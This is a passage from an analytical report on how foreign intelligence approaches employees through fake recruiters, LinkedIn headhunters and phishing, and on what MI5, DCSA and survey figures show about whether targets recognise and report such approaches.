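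China's government called the accusation "nothing but smears against China", according to NPR's *What's a Honey Trap?* (2026), and its foreign ministry described the claim as "purely unsubstantiated". Jensen Huang told House committee leaders on 1 December that he did not believe Alice was a spy or that he had ever given her sensitive information, and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The Hitavada's *Didn’t believe Alice was a spy* (2026) reports that he also said the government had never given him a "defensive briefing", a warning about her. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". Nvidia had already reinstated him in late November, after President Trump said officials believed he posed no risk to national security.

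If the officials are right about her, the relationship may have been an independently known approach, meaning one that somebody learns of from a source other than the person approached. Even then, the published accounts do not describe her making any improper request of him. If the officials are wrong, he had nothing to report. He says he never saw anything suspicious, so a count of Nvidia's contact reports would be the same either way.

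Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an approach to an executive may start with a business introduction or drinks at a conference, and rarely starts with a request for secrets. He lists warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep things secret. Most of these signs could also appear in an ordinary affair. O'Neill says that by the time a security officer raises concerns, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen.

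An executive's position adds to the difficulty. An engineer who has doubts about a new friend can ask the security team, which can tell him to stop seeing her. But the team works for the chief executive and may be reluctant to question his private life. O'Neill recommends giving other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. A company that counted only approaches reported by their targets would leave out these people's warnings.

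## How do fake recruiters work, and do their targets recognise them?

A fake recruiter can deal with hundreds of people from another country, whereas a spy who befriends an engineer at a gym has to travel and can work on only a few people at a time. On 3 June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned in their joint bulletin, *Safeguarding our secrets*, that Chinese military intelligence was using job sites in this way. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reported thousands of adverts. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated".

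### From a job advert to a request for secrets

According to the Government of Canada's copy of the bulletin, the recruiters first advertise for a foreign-policy or defence analyst on LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. They pose as a consultancy or recruitment firm and claim to be based outside China. They then rank the people who send in CVs by how likely each is to have access to sensitive information.

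Recruiters then interview some applicants, always online. They hide their identities and may ask about the applicants' contacts in government. They may ask applicants in the armed forces about their unit's activities, home base or ship. Applicants next write a trial report on a subject such as international trade or China's relations with another country. The recruiters then tell successful applicants that the client wants further reports containing more privileged information. At some point the recruiters also move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, where the job site can no longer monitor it.

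Recruits earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and may get higher sums for more sensitive material. The money can come through PayPal, Western Union or cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

The agencies list payment as the last step, but it can start earlier. In a second account accompanying the Canadian copy, the target writes paid reports during the trial stage. By the time anyone asks for something confidential, he may already have taken the recruiter's money, probably without breaking any law. In *Covert Connections*, the US Air Force officer Caleb Lisenbee points out that writing such a report is legal in many Western countries if it contains nothing secret.

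### When is there something to report?

Suppose Ruth, the invented engineer, answers an advert for a part-time job analysing data-centre costs. She could notice several warning signs from the Canadian list, such as a generic job description, an "expert" post that needs little experience, or a company with no physical address. None of these would surprise anyone who has looked for freelance work. An interviewer who asks whom she knows might just be networking, but it would be odd to ask which servers she can log in to.

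A reasonable person might therefore have something definite to report during the interview, but usually only once the client asks for non-public material. Officials describe the same delay. In a case study in the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from NZSIS, New Zealand's security service, by the time candidates realise the recruiter isn't genuine, they have often shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. An Air Force counterintelligence analyst told Brading, in *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DOD employees*, that the recruiter establishes a relationship before the conversation starts to feel suspicious.

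By then, reporting the approach would be late and awkward, because Ruth would have to tell her employer about the sideline, the money and perhaps a report that revealed more than it should have.

Requiring approval for second jobs would help. *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, 2025) advises federal staff to get permission before taking any outside work, including gig work, and to have a security officer review the offer. An AI developer with the same rule could hear about the consultancy before Ruth wrote anything, even if she suspected nothing. The rule would miss staff who hide a second job, and it wouldn't help with those who are applying for a full-time job elsewhere and don't want their current employer to know.

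There may be little time to intervene. NCSC warns that the whole cycle of hiring and payment may take only a few weeks, whereas an ordinary employer would take months.

### Why an advert probably draws fewer reports

Recruiters have often written to their targets directly on LinkedIn. According to The Record, the agencies now see them moving towards adverts, so that the target writes first. Lisenbee writes that one fake advert, posted by an agent of Chinese intelligence, drew more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances.

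Someone who applies to a fake recruiter has less reason to be suspicious than someone who gets a message from a stranger, because she thinks she knows why the recruiter is talking to her. NZSIS tells people to be wary of unsolicited offers, but that advice doesn't cover an applicant, who made the first contact. If she does become suspicious, she can't report the recruiter without revealing that she was looking for other work.

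Adverts also make it harder to say what counts as a recruitment approach. Thousands of people may scroll past one, and they shouldn't all be counted as having resisted recruitment. It makes more sense to start counting when the recruiter answers an application, but that leaves out everyone who thought the advert looked wrong and never applied, and they may be the most alert employees.

None of the agencies has published reporting rates for the two methods, so this is an inference from how the methods work. Adverts are public, so agencies, job sites and researchers can find them without help from the targets. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies had identified dozens of web domains linked to consultancies of this kind in 2025. But finding an advert doesn't reveal who answered it.

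### What did MI5 count?

Before the warning about adverts, McCallum (2021) said in *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* that MI5 had seen over 10,000 disguised approaches from foreign spies on professional networking sites. This is MI5's best-known figure.

Others have repeated the figure in ways that change its meaning. HSToday, a security news site, reported that hostile states had approached at least 10,000 UK nationals over five years. The University of Portsmouth (2022) gave the figure as over 10,000 nationals in the last year, which would make the yearly rate five times as high. The number of approaches may also be higher than the number of people approached, since a spy may try the same person more than once.

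In October 2023 McCallum gave the BBC a larger figure, which The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* reported as over 20,000 people in the UK whom Chinese spies had tried to contact online. This doesn't show that approaches had doubled, because the 2021 figure covered all foreign spies but only networking sites, whereas the 2023 figure covered only China but any online channel. Both may also be running totals, which can only go up. Lisenbee cites a German count of more than 10,000 defence and government staff approached in 2017 alone, so either approaches were far more common in Germany that year or the two countries' agencies count differently.

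MI5 has not disclosed how many of the targets replied, how many told anyone, or how many gave away information. BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* reported that "a large number" had apparently engaged with the profiles at first, which could mean 2,000 or 8,000 of the 10,000.

MI5 also has not explained how it learned of the approaches, which matters just as much. If it counted reports from the public, then everyone in the total had noticed something suspicious. If it identified some spies' accounts and traced everyone the spies had written to, the total also includes people who deleted the message and people who replied without suspecting anything.

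In the most direct official statement on recognition, McCallum said in July 2022 that few of the people Chinese intelligence targeted recognised themselves as targets, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *MI5, FBI chiefs warn over China in rare joint address* (2022). He may be right, but MI5 probably knows most about targets who stayed in touch long enough for an investigation to reach them. Those people are less likely to have noticed anything than someone who blocked the sender on the first day.

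Security training does not guarantee that targets will recognise a fake recruiter. Lisenbee describes a US Air Force "security specialist" who corresponded for five years with Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean whom US officials caught working for Chinese intelligence in 2020. The specialist also recommended him on LinkedIn in at least eight categories, which made Yeo look more credible to the next target.

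### Two headhunters who may have been real

On 18 November 2025 MI5 warned British lawmakers about two LinkedIn profiles, in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. Hui (2025), in *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*, reported that the profiles were being used to approach people "at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security, and that other recruiters' profiles were being used in the same way. The Chinese embassy denied the allegations.

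Officials said in the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* that they believed the two were legitimate headhunters working for Chinese intelligence. If so, "fake recruiter" is a slightly misleading name, and checking that a recruiter exists does less to rule out an intelligence approach than it might seem. Qiu had more than 500 connections, including people in the Conservative Party and large companies. A newspaper article on the alert, *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, explains that a headhunter in China makes the first contact and then refers the target to an intelligence officer, who poses as a manager or client. Some of the client companies are also genuine.

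The article also describes two people who ignored the headhunters. Qiu offered part-time consultancy work to James Price, a former Conservative special adviser, and sent him a long message about a battery company. Price took it for "either spam or something more malicious" and stopped responding. An aide to the Conservative MP Neil O'Brien did not reply to a message Shen wrote in broken English. Both resisted, since neither gave the recruiters anything, but the article doesn't mention either of them reporting the messages at the time.

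This seems to be common. The analyst who spoke to Brading complained that people ignore such messages and forget about them, although even an ignored message would help investigators. Clumsy English probably makes the problem worse, because the messages then look like spam, which most people delete without telling anyone.

Qiu revealed more in one of her adverts, which asked for an "insider" in politics or the economy to write up to ten reports a year. A civil servant could reasonably have reported the advert without waiting for an interview.

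GB News' *China launches 'covert and calculated' effort to recruit British MPs... using LinkedIn*, citing The Telegraph, adds that the pair tried to contact employees at Amazon and Meta. Both companies develop AI models, though the headhunters may have been more interested in staff who deal with governments than in engineers.

MI5 made the profiles much easier to recognise by naming them. Anyone in Parliament could search their messages for two names instead of judging whether a stranger seemed odd. Security officials told the newspaper that one purpose of the alert was to find MPs, peers and staff whom the headhunters had already drawn in. An AI developer could also name suspect profiles to its staff, but only those it knows about.

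### What professionals told researchers in Portsmouth

MI5 has described the problem only in words, but two surveys by criminologists at the University of Portsmouth provide figures. In April 2022 Mark Button and David Shepherd surveyed 1,000 UK professionals who used LinkedIn or Facebook for professional networking. Three-quarters said they had knowingly received link requests from suspicious profiles. Even so, 51% accepted link requests automatically, and 45% believed it was rare for anyone to target individuals. Asked about the motives behind fake profiles, 80% thought of fraud and 64% of economic espionage. More than half could not name a state that posts such profiles.

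The university estimated from these answers that 16.8 million LinkedIn users, 51% of about 33 million, may have accepted unknown contacts. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the 1,000 respondents behave like everyone else on the site.

The later survey had 2,000 respondents from a Qualtrics panel, a commercial pool of people who answer online questionnaires. According to the University of Portsmouth (2025), 77% had received link requests from strangers, 80% had seen suspicious or fake accounts, and more than half were not confident they could spot a fake. In *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, Button, Shepherd and Jung (2025) concluded that a quarter of professionals were ill-prepared, because they didn't check link requests or accepted them despite risky features. They also found that people who preferred to connect with others like themselves tended to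 reject profiles with signs of espionage, while people who enjoyed meeting different kinds of people were more susceptible.

The 51% in 2022 is for people who accept requests automatically, while the quarter in 2025 combines people who don't check with people who accept risky profiles. The lower figure is therefore not evidence of an improvement.

In the 2025 survey, 22% of respondents didn't understand what counts as confidential information. In the later steps of recruitment, someone like that could write harmless reports for a consultancy for months and not notice when the client began asking for confidential information.

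Both surveys depend on what people noticed, remembered and were willing to admit. Respondents can't report a request as suspicious if it seemed normal to them, so the three-quarters figure leaves out the most skilful approaches. The figure also includes approaches from fraudsters and trolls, because respondents who distrust a profile rarely learn who was behind it. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, particularly in a survey about security.

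Accepting a link request is also a much smaller step than handing over a secret. Button and colleagues studied only that first step, so their figure of a quarter is not an estimate of how many professionals a spy could recruit. The university's announcements of the two surveys do not include the number of respondents who reported a suspicious request to an employer, a website or the authorities.

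The surveys help to explain why people fail to suspect the right stranger, because an employee who treated every stranger as a spy would almost always be wrong. The university puts the number of professionals in the UK at 12.8 million. If 77% of them have had a link request from a stranger, that is nearly 10 million people. MI5 said Chinese spies had tried to contact 20,000 people, which would be about one in 500 of that group. Even if MI5 had missed nine out of ten targets, the proportion would be only about one in 50.

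### Has the official advice worked?

The British campaign Think Before You Link began in the civil service in April 2021. It advises people to recognise, realise, report and remove. CPNI, which designed it with behavioural scientists, published some results that June. The campaign had reached over 450,000 civil servants. Visits to its website rose by 3,630% from a month earlier, people downloaded the videos more than 1,100 times on the day after the press coverage, and a short LinkedIn advertising run got over 85,000 views.

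All of these figures measure attention, so they don't show whether civil servants who watched a video stopped accepting every link request, or whether those who reported fake recruiters had visited the website.

The campaign's own materials contain a better test. In its briefing pack for senior managers, CPNI advises organisations to take baseline measurements before a 12-week campaign, then look at their reporting statistics and run surveys or focus groups in the four weeks afterwards. An employer that did this could see whether reports had risen, but to learn whether staff had become better at recognising approaches, it would also need to check how many of the new reports were about real approaches.

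In May 2022 CPNI added an app to its campaign to help people review a profile and report it. Three years later, the University of Portsmouth judged that the "self-policing approach" of many agencies wasn't working well, because one in four professionals were not prepared. The survey isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group and the proportion might have been one in two without the campaign.

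The advice also fits direct messages better than adverts. "Recognise the profile?" is a sensible question about a stranger who wants to connect, but a job applicant doesn't expect to know the person doing the hiring. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) refers job seekers to separate guidance, *Applicant Beware*.

In 2020 the FBI released *The Nevernight Connection*, a short film about spies who target people with security clearances on social media. The American NCSC was still recommending it in 2025 alongside the British campaign. A film can show how gradually a friendly job turns into espionage, which a wallet card with four verbs can't. But its viewing figures would be no better a measure of how many people report approaches than visits to CPNI's website.

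### The false Anthropic employee

Hackers, like recruiters, use flattering invitations. In February 2026 someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, asking for feedback on the military's use of the company's Claude models. The security company Proofpoint attributed the email to a China-aligned hacking group it calls TA419. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reported that the same group began another campaign in July, impersonating Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The group invited experts to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls.

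The July emails began much like those from a fake consultancy. They seemed intended only to start a conversation, and didn't ask for a password or link to a login page. If the expert replied, the hackers sent a link that led to a fake Microsoft sign-in window. This let them capture the password and the logged-in session, even if the expert completed a second security check.

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) classes the July campaigns as credential phishing, the theft of login details by deception. They were not recruitment approaches, because the hackers wanted to use the experts' accounts themselves and never asked anyone to misuse their access. An expert who typed in a password would have been fooled, which is a different failure from accepting a bribe. The targets worked at think tanks, universities and law firms, so the case is not evidence of how AI developers' own staff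 respond. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that there were fewer than ten targets, and Otto noted that Proofpoint did not say whether the hackers had got into any accounts.

An expert would have been right to report the first July email, but nobody reading that report could have known whether the sender wanted to steal a password or recruit an informant.

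## What must US clearance holders report, and what do the totals show?

Americans with security clearances often have to report a suspicious message, whereas the British professionals who answered the Portsmouth surveys could delete one without breaking a rule. This contact-reporting duty, which covers defined kinds of contact, comes from *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence. The director signed the directive in December 2016, and it took effect on 12 June 2017. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, an ODNI briefing for government staff, gives the aim as consistent and more timely reporting across the federal government.

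Clearance holders are a useful group to study because they are trained every year on their duty to report, they can lose their clearance for ignoring it, and a government agency publishes totals of what defence contractors report. If counts of reports could measure resistance in any workforce, they could probably do so in this one.

### Who has to report

The duty to report applies to anyone who has access to classified information or holds a "sensitive position", a government-related job from which a person could seriously harm national security even without seeing anything classified. ODNI includes contractors, consultants, grantees and licensees as well as civil servants. Most of the exemptions are for senior officials, such as the President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and state governors.

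An engineer at an AI developer, even one with access to the company's model weights, therefore has the duty to report only if she also holds a clearance or a sensitive position.

### Suspected spies and foreign friends

SEAD 3 has separate reporting rules for foreign friends and suspected spies. Everyone under the directive must report any unofficial contact, even a single conversation, with a known or suspected "foreign intelligence entity", a term that covers foreign intelligence services, international terrorists and other people who spy on the United States. The rule applies only if the employee knows or suspects that the contact is such an entity, so someone who mistakes a spy for a headhunter has nothing to report under this rule.

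Clearance holders must report any close continuing relationship with a foreign national, which ODNI defines as one that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, even if nobody suspects anything. They must also report any contact in which they and a foreign national exchange personal information, whether they met at a conference or online. They don't have to report limited or casual public contact. After the first report, they have to send an update only if the relationship changes significantly.

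The rule about ties can give an employer a contact's name long before anyone recognises an approach. The Tesla employee had known Kriuchkov, a Russian, since 2016. If he had held a clearance, he might have had to report the friendship years before Kriuchkov mentioned malware, depending on how close they were. The rule would have been less useful in the Google engineer's case, because the woman at the gym claimed to be Californian and he knew of no foreign national to report.

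Reports of foreign ties are not evidence of resistance, because a clearance holder who reports a Danish girlfriend, for example, hasn't refused anything. Adding such reports to the reports of suspected spies would produce a large total, but most of the reports in it would be about people's private lives.

The boundaries are also hard to apply. Two researchers who swap phone numbers after a talk have arguably exchanged personal information, but their meeting may also count as casual public contact. ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*, issued in May 2017, leaves each department or agency to set its own thresholds. Two employees with identical contacts could therefore have different reporting duties, and one agency could receive more reports than another only because its rule is stricter.

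Australia's contact reporting scheme combines the same two ideas more simply. The Victorian Government tells employees to report suspicious or ongoing contact, which covers both suspected spies and growing friendships. Employees don't have to decide which kind of contact it is, or whether the other person is an intelligence officer.

### Bribes, threats and clearance levels

A separate part of SEAD 3 covers bribes and threats. People with access to Secret or Confidential information, or in the lowest grade of sensitive position, must report attempted "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement". ODNI repeats this requirement for people with Top Secret access or in higher-grade sensitive positions. Together, the two lists seem to cover everyone subject to the directive.

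This item nearly matches the definition of a recruitment approach, but it covers only attempts to obtain classified information or other information that the law specifically forbids the employee to disclose. It doesn't clearly cover a bribe for an ordinary customer list or for running malware on a computer that holds no protected information. The outsider's nationality doesn't matter, so an American's offer of money for classified documents counts.

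People with Top Secret access must report much more about their own lives, including foreign property, foreign bank accounts, direct involvement in a foreign business, marriage, and any foreign roommate who stays for more than 30 days. They must also report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. The advance that Kriuchkov's group agreed to pay, between $8,500 and $11,000, could have been above or below that threshold. A fake consultancy that pays a few thousand dollars for each report might stay below it for some time.

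Under SEAD 3, people with only Secret access don't have to report windfalls or involvement in a foreign business, though their agency can add its own rules. An engineer with a Secret clearance who wrote a harmless paid paper for a consultancy abroad might therefore not have to report it, unless she had exchanged personal information with a client she knew to be foreign. According to the Five Eyes agencies, many fake recruiters begin by commissioning this kind of paper.

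An employee who has sold secrets is unlikely to report the payment. The reporting requirement may still help catch them, because an investigator who finds unreported money can act on the omission without first proving where the money came from.

### Reporting colleagues, and the penalty for silence

Clearance holders must also report on each other. ODNI's list of signs to report includes unexplained wealth, heavy debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, crime, misuse of government computers and an unwillingness to follow security rules. It includes apparent mental health problems if they might affect a colleague's ability to protect classified information. It also covers anything else that raises doubts about whether a colleague should keep a clearance.

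If Google's engineers had worked under such a rule, Linwei Ding's request that an intern swipe his badge for him would arguably have been reportable. ODNI notes in its briefing that after several espionage cases, co-workers said they had noticed unusual behaviour but hadn't known how or to whom to report it.

Reports about colleagues can help identify people who may have accepted a bribe or might be vulnerable to one, but they provide very little evidence about people who refused, because someone who turned down a bribe shows none of the listed signs.

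Someone who doesn't report can face administrative action, which may include losing eligibility for a clearance. SEAD 3 sets no fine or prison term, but an employee whose work is classified can lose their job if they lose their clearance. Agencies handle discipline themselves, and according to the ODNI answers, they decide how serious a failure to report has to be before they punish it.

The penalty for not reporting only works if someone might find out. Investigators can check records of marriages, property and bank accounts, but an employee who turns down a bribe leaves almost no evidence. The penalty therefore probably does least to encourage reports of refused approaches, which would be the strongest evidence of resistance.

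### One consulting offer, from inbox to total

Companies that do classified work have their own reporting duty under 32 CFR Part 117, which also applies SEAD 3 to their staff. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, estimates that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees the contractors on 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts. Contractors had to follow Part 117 from 24 August 2021, but DCSA didn't start checking their compliance with SEAD 3 until 1 March 2022.

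Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, leaves the AI developer for a company that makes radar software, and gets a Secret clearance. A consultancy she has never heard of emails her from abroad, offering $300 for an hour-long phone call about radar market trends. SEAD 3 may not require her to do anything yet, because she doesn't suspect the sender is a spy, has no continuing tie to him, and hasn't been asked for anything secret.

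DCSA would still like Ruth to report the email. It calls this method "exploitation of experts", and its news release about the methods foreign entities use urges contractors' staff to report suspicious contacts (DCSA, 2026). Ruth may forward the email if she has read the release, but otherwise she will probably say she is busy and forget about it.

The consultancy then writes again and offers $2,000 if she will describe how her company's radar performed in classified tests. This is attempted enticement, so she now has to report it to the facility security officer, who runs security at her site. An appendix to SEAD 3 lists what to include: the date, the names of the people involved, how they contacted her and from what electronic address, what information they wanted, and the background and current state of the matter.

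The officer sends DCSA a suspicious contact report (SCR). Even this step involves some judgement. If the consultancy has also written to 30 of Ruth's colleagues, the officer could choose to send one report or 31, which would make a big difference to a small company's total.

DCSA's counterintelligence agents and analysts review the report and decide whether the email was probably a foreign attempt to get protected information or technology, or to compromise an employee. If they decide it probably was, DCSA counts the offer as an incident in its annual figures and classifies it by method of operation (exploitation of experts) and method of contact (email). Otherwise, it counts only towards the larger total of reports received.

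The list in the appendix has no entry for whether Ruth refused. A careful officer would mention her answer in the entry for the current state of the matter, but the annual figures don't separate employees who refused from those who hesitated or agreed. If she had taken the first $300 and reported only the second email, DCSA could have counted the incident the same way.

### Four years of totals

DCSA publishes its figures by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. The figures for 2018 come from *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, DCSA's annual report on foreign attempts to get technology from contractors. HSToday published the main findings for 2021, and IANS reported the totals for 2024 and 2025.

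| Fiscal year | Reports received | Incidents after review | Incidents per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nearly 50,000 | 6,026 | 12 |
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" | Unknown |
| 2024 | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 | 8 |
| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 | 13 |

The publication dates can mislead because DCSA released its report on fiscal 2024 in January 2026 and announced the next one on 17 September of the same year. The later report is 42 pages long, according to a listing by Targeted News Service.

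The figures cover cleared contractors, including universities that do classified work. They exclude government employees, as well as an AI developer's staff unless the company has a cleared facility. In 2018, DCSA described AI as highly targeted within the software category. Software accounted for only 2% of that year's incidents, or about 120, though DCSA could not identify the technology in almost half of all incidents.

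### Why 6,026 is not the start of a trend

Contractors sent DCSA nearly 50,000 reports of suspicious contacts in 2018 and about 32,000 in 2024, a fall of about a third. For 2018, DCSA published a figure of 6,026 "suspicious contact reports", but it used that term only for the reports that survived its review. Later totals include everything contractors sent in, so comparing the 2024 total with 6,026 would wrongly suggest that reports had risen fivefold.

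The 6,026 reports counted for 2018 should be compared with the later incident counts, but even that comparison is shaky. For 2018, DCSA counted a report if there was at least an even chance that someone had tried to get unauthorised access to information or technology, or to compromise an employee. For 2021, HSToday's summary describes incidents that "likely involved" a foreign entity. If reviewers now exclude cases with only an even chance, the number of incidents would fall even if foreign spies' activity hadn't changed. The published wording doesn't show how many of the 6,026 were even-chance cases.

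The totals of reports may not be fully comparable either, because DCSA referred to reports of suspicious "activities" in 2018 and of suspicious "contacts" in 2021. "Activities" could include an unidentified drone over a factory, which would hardly count as a contact.

A change in the number of contractors explains little of the fall in reports. There were about 13,000 cleared facilities in 2018, and the 2021 edition of DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* estimates 12,550. Reports per facility therefore halved, from about 3.8 a year to 1.9. The rise from 24,000 reports in 2021 to 32,000 in 2024 might partly reflect SEAD 3, because fiscal 2021 ended five months before DCSA began checking whether contractors followed it. Contractors were sending in tens of thousands of reports before then, so SEAD 3 can't explain the whole total.

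### Fewer reports, more incidents

Between 2024 and 2025, reports fell by about 31% while incidents rose by about 7%. The decline was entirely in reports that DCSA reviewed and did not count as incidents, which fell from about 29,300 to 19,100.

Security officers may have started filtering out junk reports instead of forwarding them, or better email software may have blocked more mass-mailed fraud. In either case, DCSA would have lost reports it didn't need. Employees may also have become less willing to report, but then reports of real attempts should have fallen too, unless there were more attempts. The small rise in incidents could also have come from reviewers examining reports more closely because they had 10,000 fewer to read.

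Even if DCSA's reviewers never made a mistake, the totals would not show how many attempts there were, or whether contractors became more vigilant. If foreign entities made 10,000 attempts in each year, contractors would have reported 27% of them in 2024 and 29% in 2025. If the number of attempts instead doubled to 20,000 in 2025, the same totals would mean that contractors reported only 14.5% of them that year.

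The ratio also depends on what DCSA counts as serious. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that DCSA had received over 32,000 SCRs in a year, apparently fiscal 2024, and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. The upper figure gives more than 12 incidents per 100 reports, close to the ratio for 2025. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, a DCSA official called Redding spoke of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports, or between 13 and 17 per 100. These figures were probably rounded for speeches, and they may describe different stages of the review. But the ratios they give differ from the published 2024 ratio by as much as the published 2024 and 2025 ratios differ from each other.

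A rising ratio is therefore weak evidence that staff have become better at recognising approaches. A contractor could easily raise the ratio by telling staff to report only when they were certain, but it would then miss the early, ambiguous emails that DCSA most wants to see.

### Most incidents are not bribes

Job applications were the largest group of incidents in fiscal 2024. DCSA found that 28% of reported attempts were résumés sent to cleared companies, which is about 760 if the percentage refers to the 2,700 incidents. The worry is that an applicant wants the job, or a research place, to get access to protected technology. Such an applicant may be a spy but, like the false applicants at Anthropic, isn't trying to recruit existing staff.

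Some of the applicants may not have been spies either. Résumés made up a third of all reported attempts in 2021, and HSToday's summary links 35% of those to the Near East, where the applicants included students who wanted to do postgraduate research at American universities with sensitive projects. A student who wants to study radar may send the same letter as one told to do so by an intelligence service, so DCSA's reviewers can only judge which is more likely.

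DCSA said in its release that foreign adversaries "increasingly" use résumés and job offers. Résumés made up 15% of incidents in 2018, a third in 2021 and 28% in 2024, so their share in 2024 was higher than in 2018 but lower than in 2021.

The 2018 edition gives a rough upper limit on how many incidents could have been recruitment approaches. Attempts to acquire technology, requests for information, and cyber operations made up 54% of the incidents. In electronics, the most targeted field, 79% of incidents were attempted acquisitions, and in 283 cases the outsider made the attempt by email. An employee who declines to sell a restricted microchip to a foreign buyer may be following export rules without facing any personal temptation.

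Adding résumés and the exploitation of business activity, at 10%, brings the total to 79%. The remaining fifth or so, roughly 1,270 incidents, covers every other method, including theft, surveillance, and the exploitation of relationships and of insiders' access. Some of the requests for information may have been elicitation, which would raise the limit, but attempts to turn an employee seem unlikely to have made up most of the 6,026 incidents.

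Personal contact was the method in only 7% of the 2018 incidents, or about 420. This category would presumably include an encounter like the one at the Google engineer's gym. In-person approaches may really be rare, because they are expensive for the spy, but they are also easy to leave unreported. Software or a colleague may notice an email on a company system, but the security officer learns of a conversation at a bar only if the employee mentions it.

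Paid consultations may be a growing part of the count. "Exploitation of experts" was the second most common method in 2021, with less than half as many incidents as résumés, or under 17% of the total. In its September 2026 announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, DCSA listed "expert outreach" first among foreign methods, ahead of employment-related approaches. The order may not reflect frequency, but if it does, the latest total contains more offers like the one to Ruth than earlier totals did, and is slightly more relevant to resistance.

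### What DCSA doesn't know

The biggest gap in DCSA's figures is the foreign activity that contractors fail to notice or report. In the 2018 edition, DCSA wrote that it "cannot estimate in this forum" how much there is. The forum was an unclassified report, and DCSA produces a classified companion every year, so it might have a secret estimate. US agencies presumably learn of some approaches from intercepted messages or captured spies, and DCSA could check whether contractors had reported them. However, on the next page of the unclassified report, DCSA states without qualification that the volume of unnoticed and unreported incidents is unknown.

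Security reviews can't find an approach that an employee never mentioned, though they can check whether a company has trained its staff and whether its security officer forwards what they report. GAO found that DCSA carried out over 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025, enough to cover at most about a third of the roughly 13,000 cleared facilities.

DCSA regards each incident a contractor reports as partly a success, because somebody at the facility noticed an attempt and passed it on. That is reasonable, but it makes facilities that reported no incidents hard to judge. Contractors reported about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 across some 13,000 facilities, so at least three-quarters of the facilities reported none. Many of these are probably small sites that don't interest any foreign intelligence service. Others may have had approaches that nobody reported.

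## When do reporting and resistance come apart?

If a defence contractor's staff report no approaches all year, they might be taking bribes, or they might be refusing them without telling anyone. Much of the research on why staff keep quiet comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Department of Defense founded in 1986 after learning that a Navy radioman, John Walker, had betrayed secrets for 20 years. PERSEREC's studies mostly deal with reports about colleagues, and not all of the reasons for keeping quiet about a colleague apply equally to an employee who has been approached herself.

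### Why people who notice something keep quiet

For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed 45 managers at 20 federal agencies. They also held focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees, most of whom had Top Secret clearances or higher. Focus group participants accepted that they had a duty to report colleagues, yet the managers said very few reports came in.

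Doubt was a large part of the explanation. Employees said they would report an obvious breach, but in a "gray area" they tended to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of Walker's spy ring, saw him copying a sensitive communications line and knew he took classified papers home, but they assumed he was keeping up with his work. An engineer who gets an odd consulting offer can explain it away just as easily, though she has less reason to because she owes the sender nothing.

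Many people also dislike informing. Theodore Sarbin, who reviewed the research for PERSEREC, argued that people learn early to see informing as a serious moral breach, and that a written rule is unlikely to change their minds. This is a good argument about colleagues but a weak one about strangers, since hardly anyone would think of reporting an unknown consultancy as snitching. It is stronger when the recruiter is a friend, as in the Tesla case, where the employee had to turn in a man he had just spent a weekend with at Lake Tahoe.

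Someone reporting her own encounter probably fears for her clearance more than someone reporting a colleague does. Supervisors in the focus groups worried that security officers would end a subordinate's career over a problem that might soon pass. One joked, "With Security, it's the death penalty!" Managers said that the government's zero-tolerance policy discouraged people from reporting themselves as well as others. If Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, has already taken $300 from the consultancy, reporting the encounter puts her clearance at risk immediately, whereas staying silent does so only if somebody finds out. Unlike someone reporting a colleague, she may also feel foolish for having trusted the consultancy.

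A bad experience can put people off reporting again. One supervisor found it very hard to tell an investigator that a woman should not hold a clearance, but did so. The authorities dismissed the supervisor's concern, and not long afterwards the woman had a nervous breakdown. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before doing anything like that again. Employees may likewise not report a second contact if the security team dismisses their first report.

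According to the managers, people rarely reported themselves, but they did so more often than they reported anyone else, and often just before a periodic reinvestigation of their clearance. Some apparently spoke up because they expected to be asked. An employer that waits for staff to come forward may therefore hear less than one that asks.

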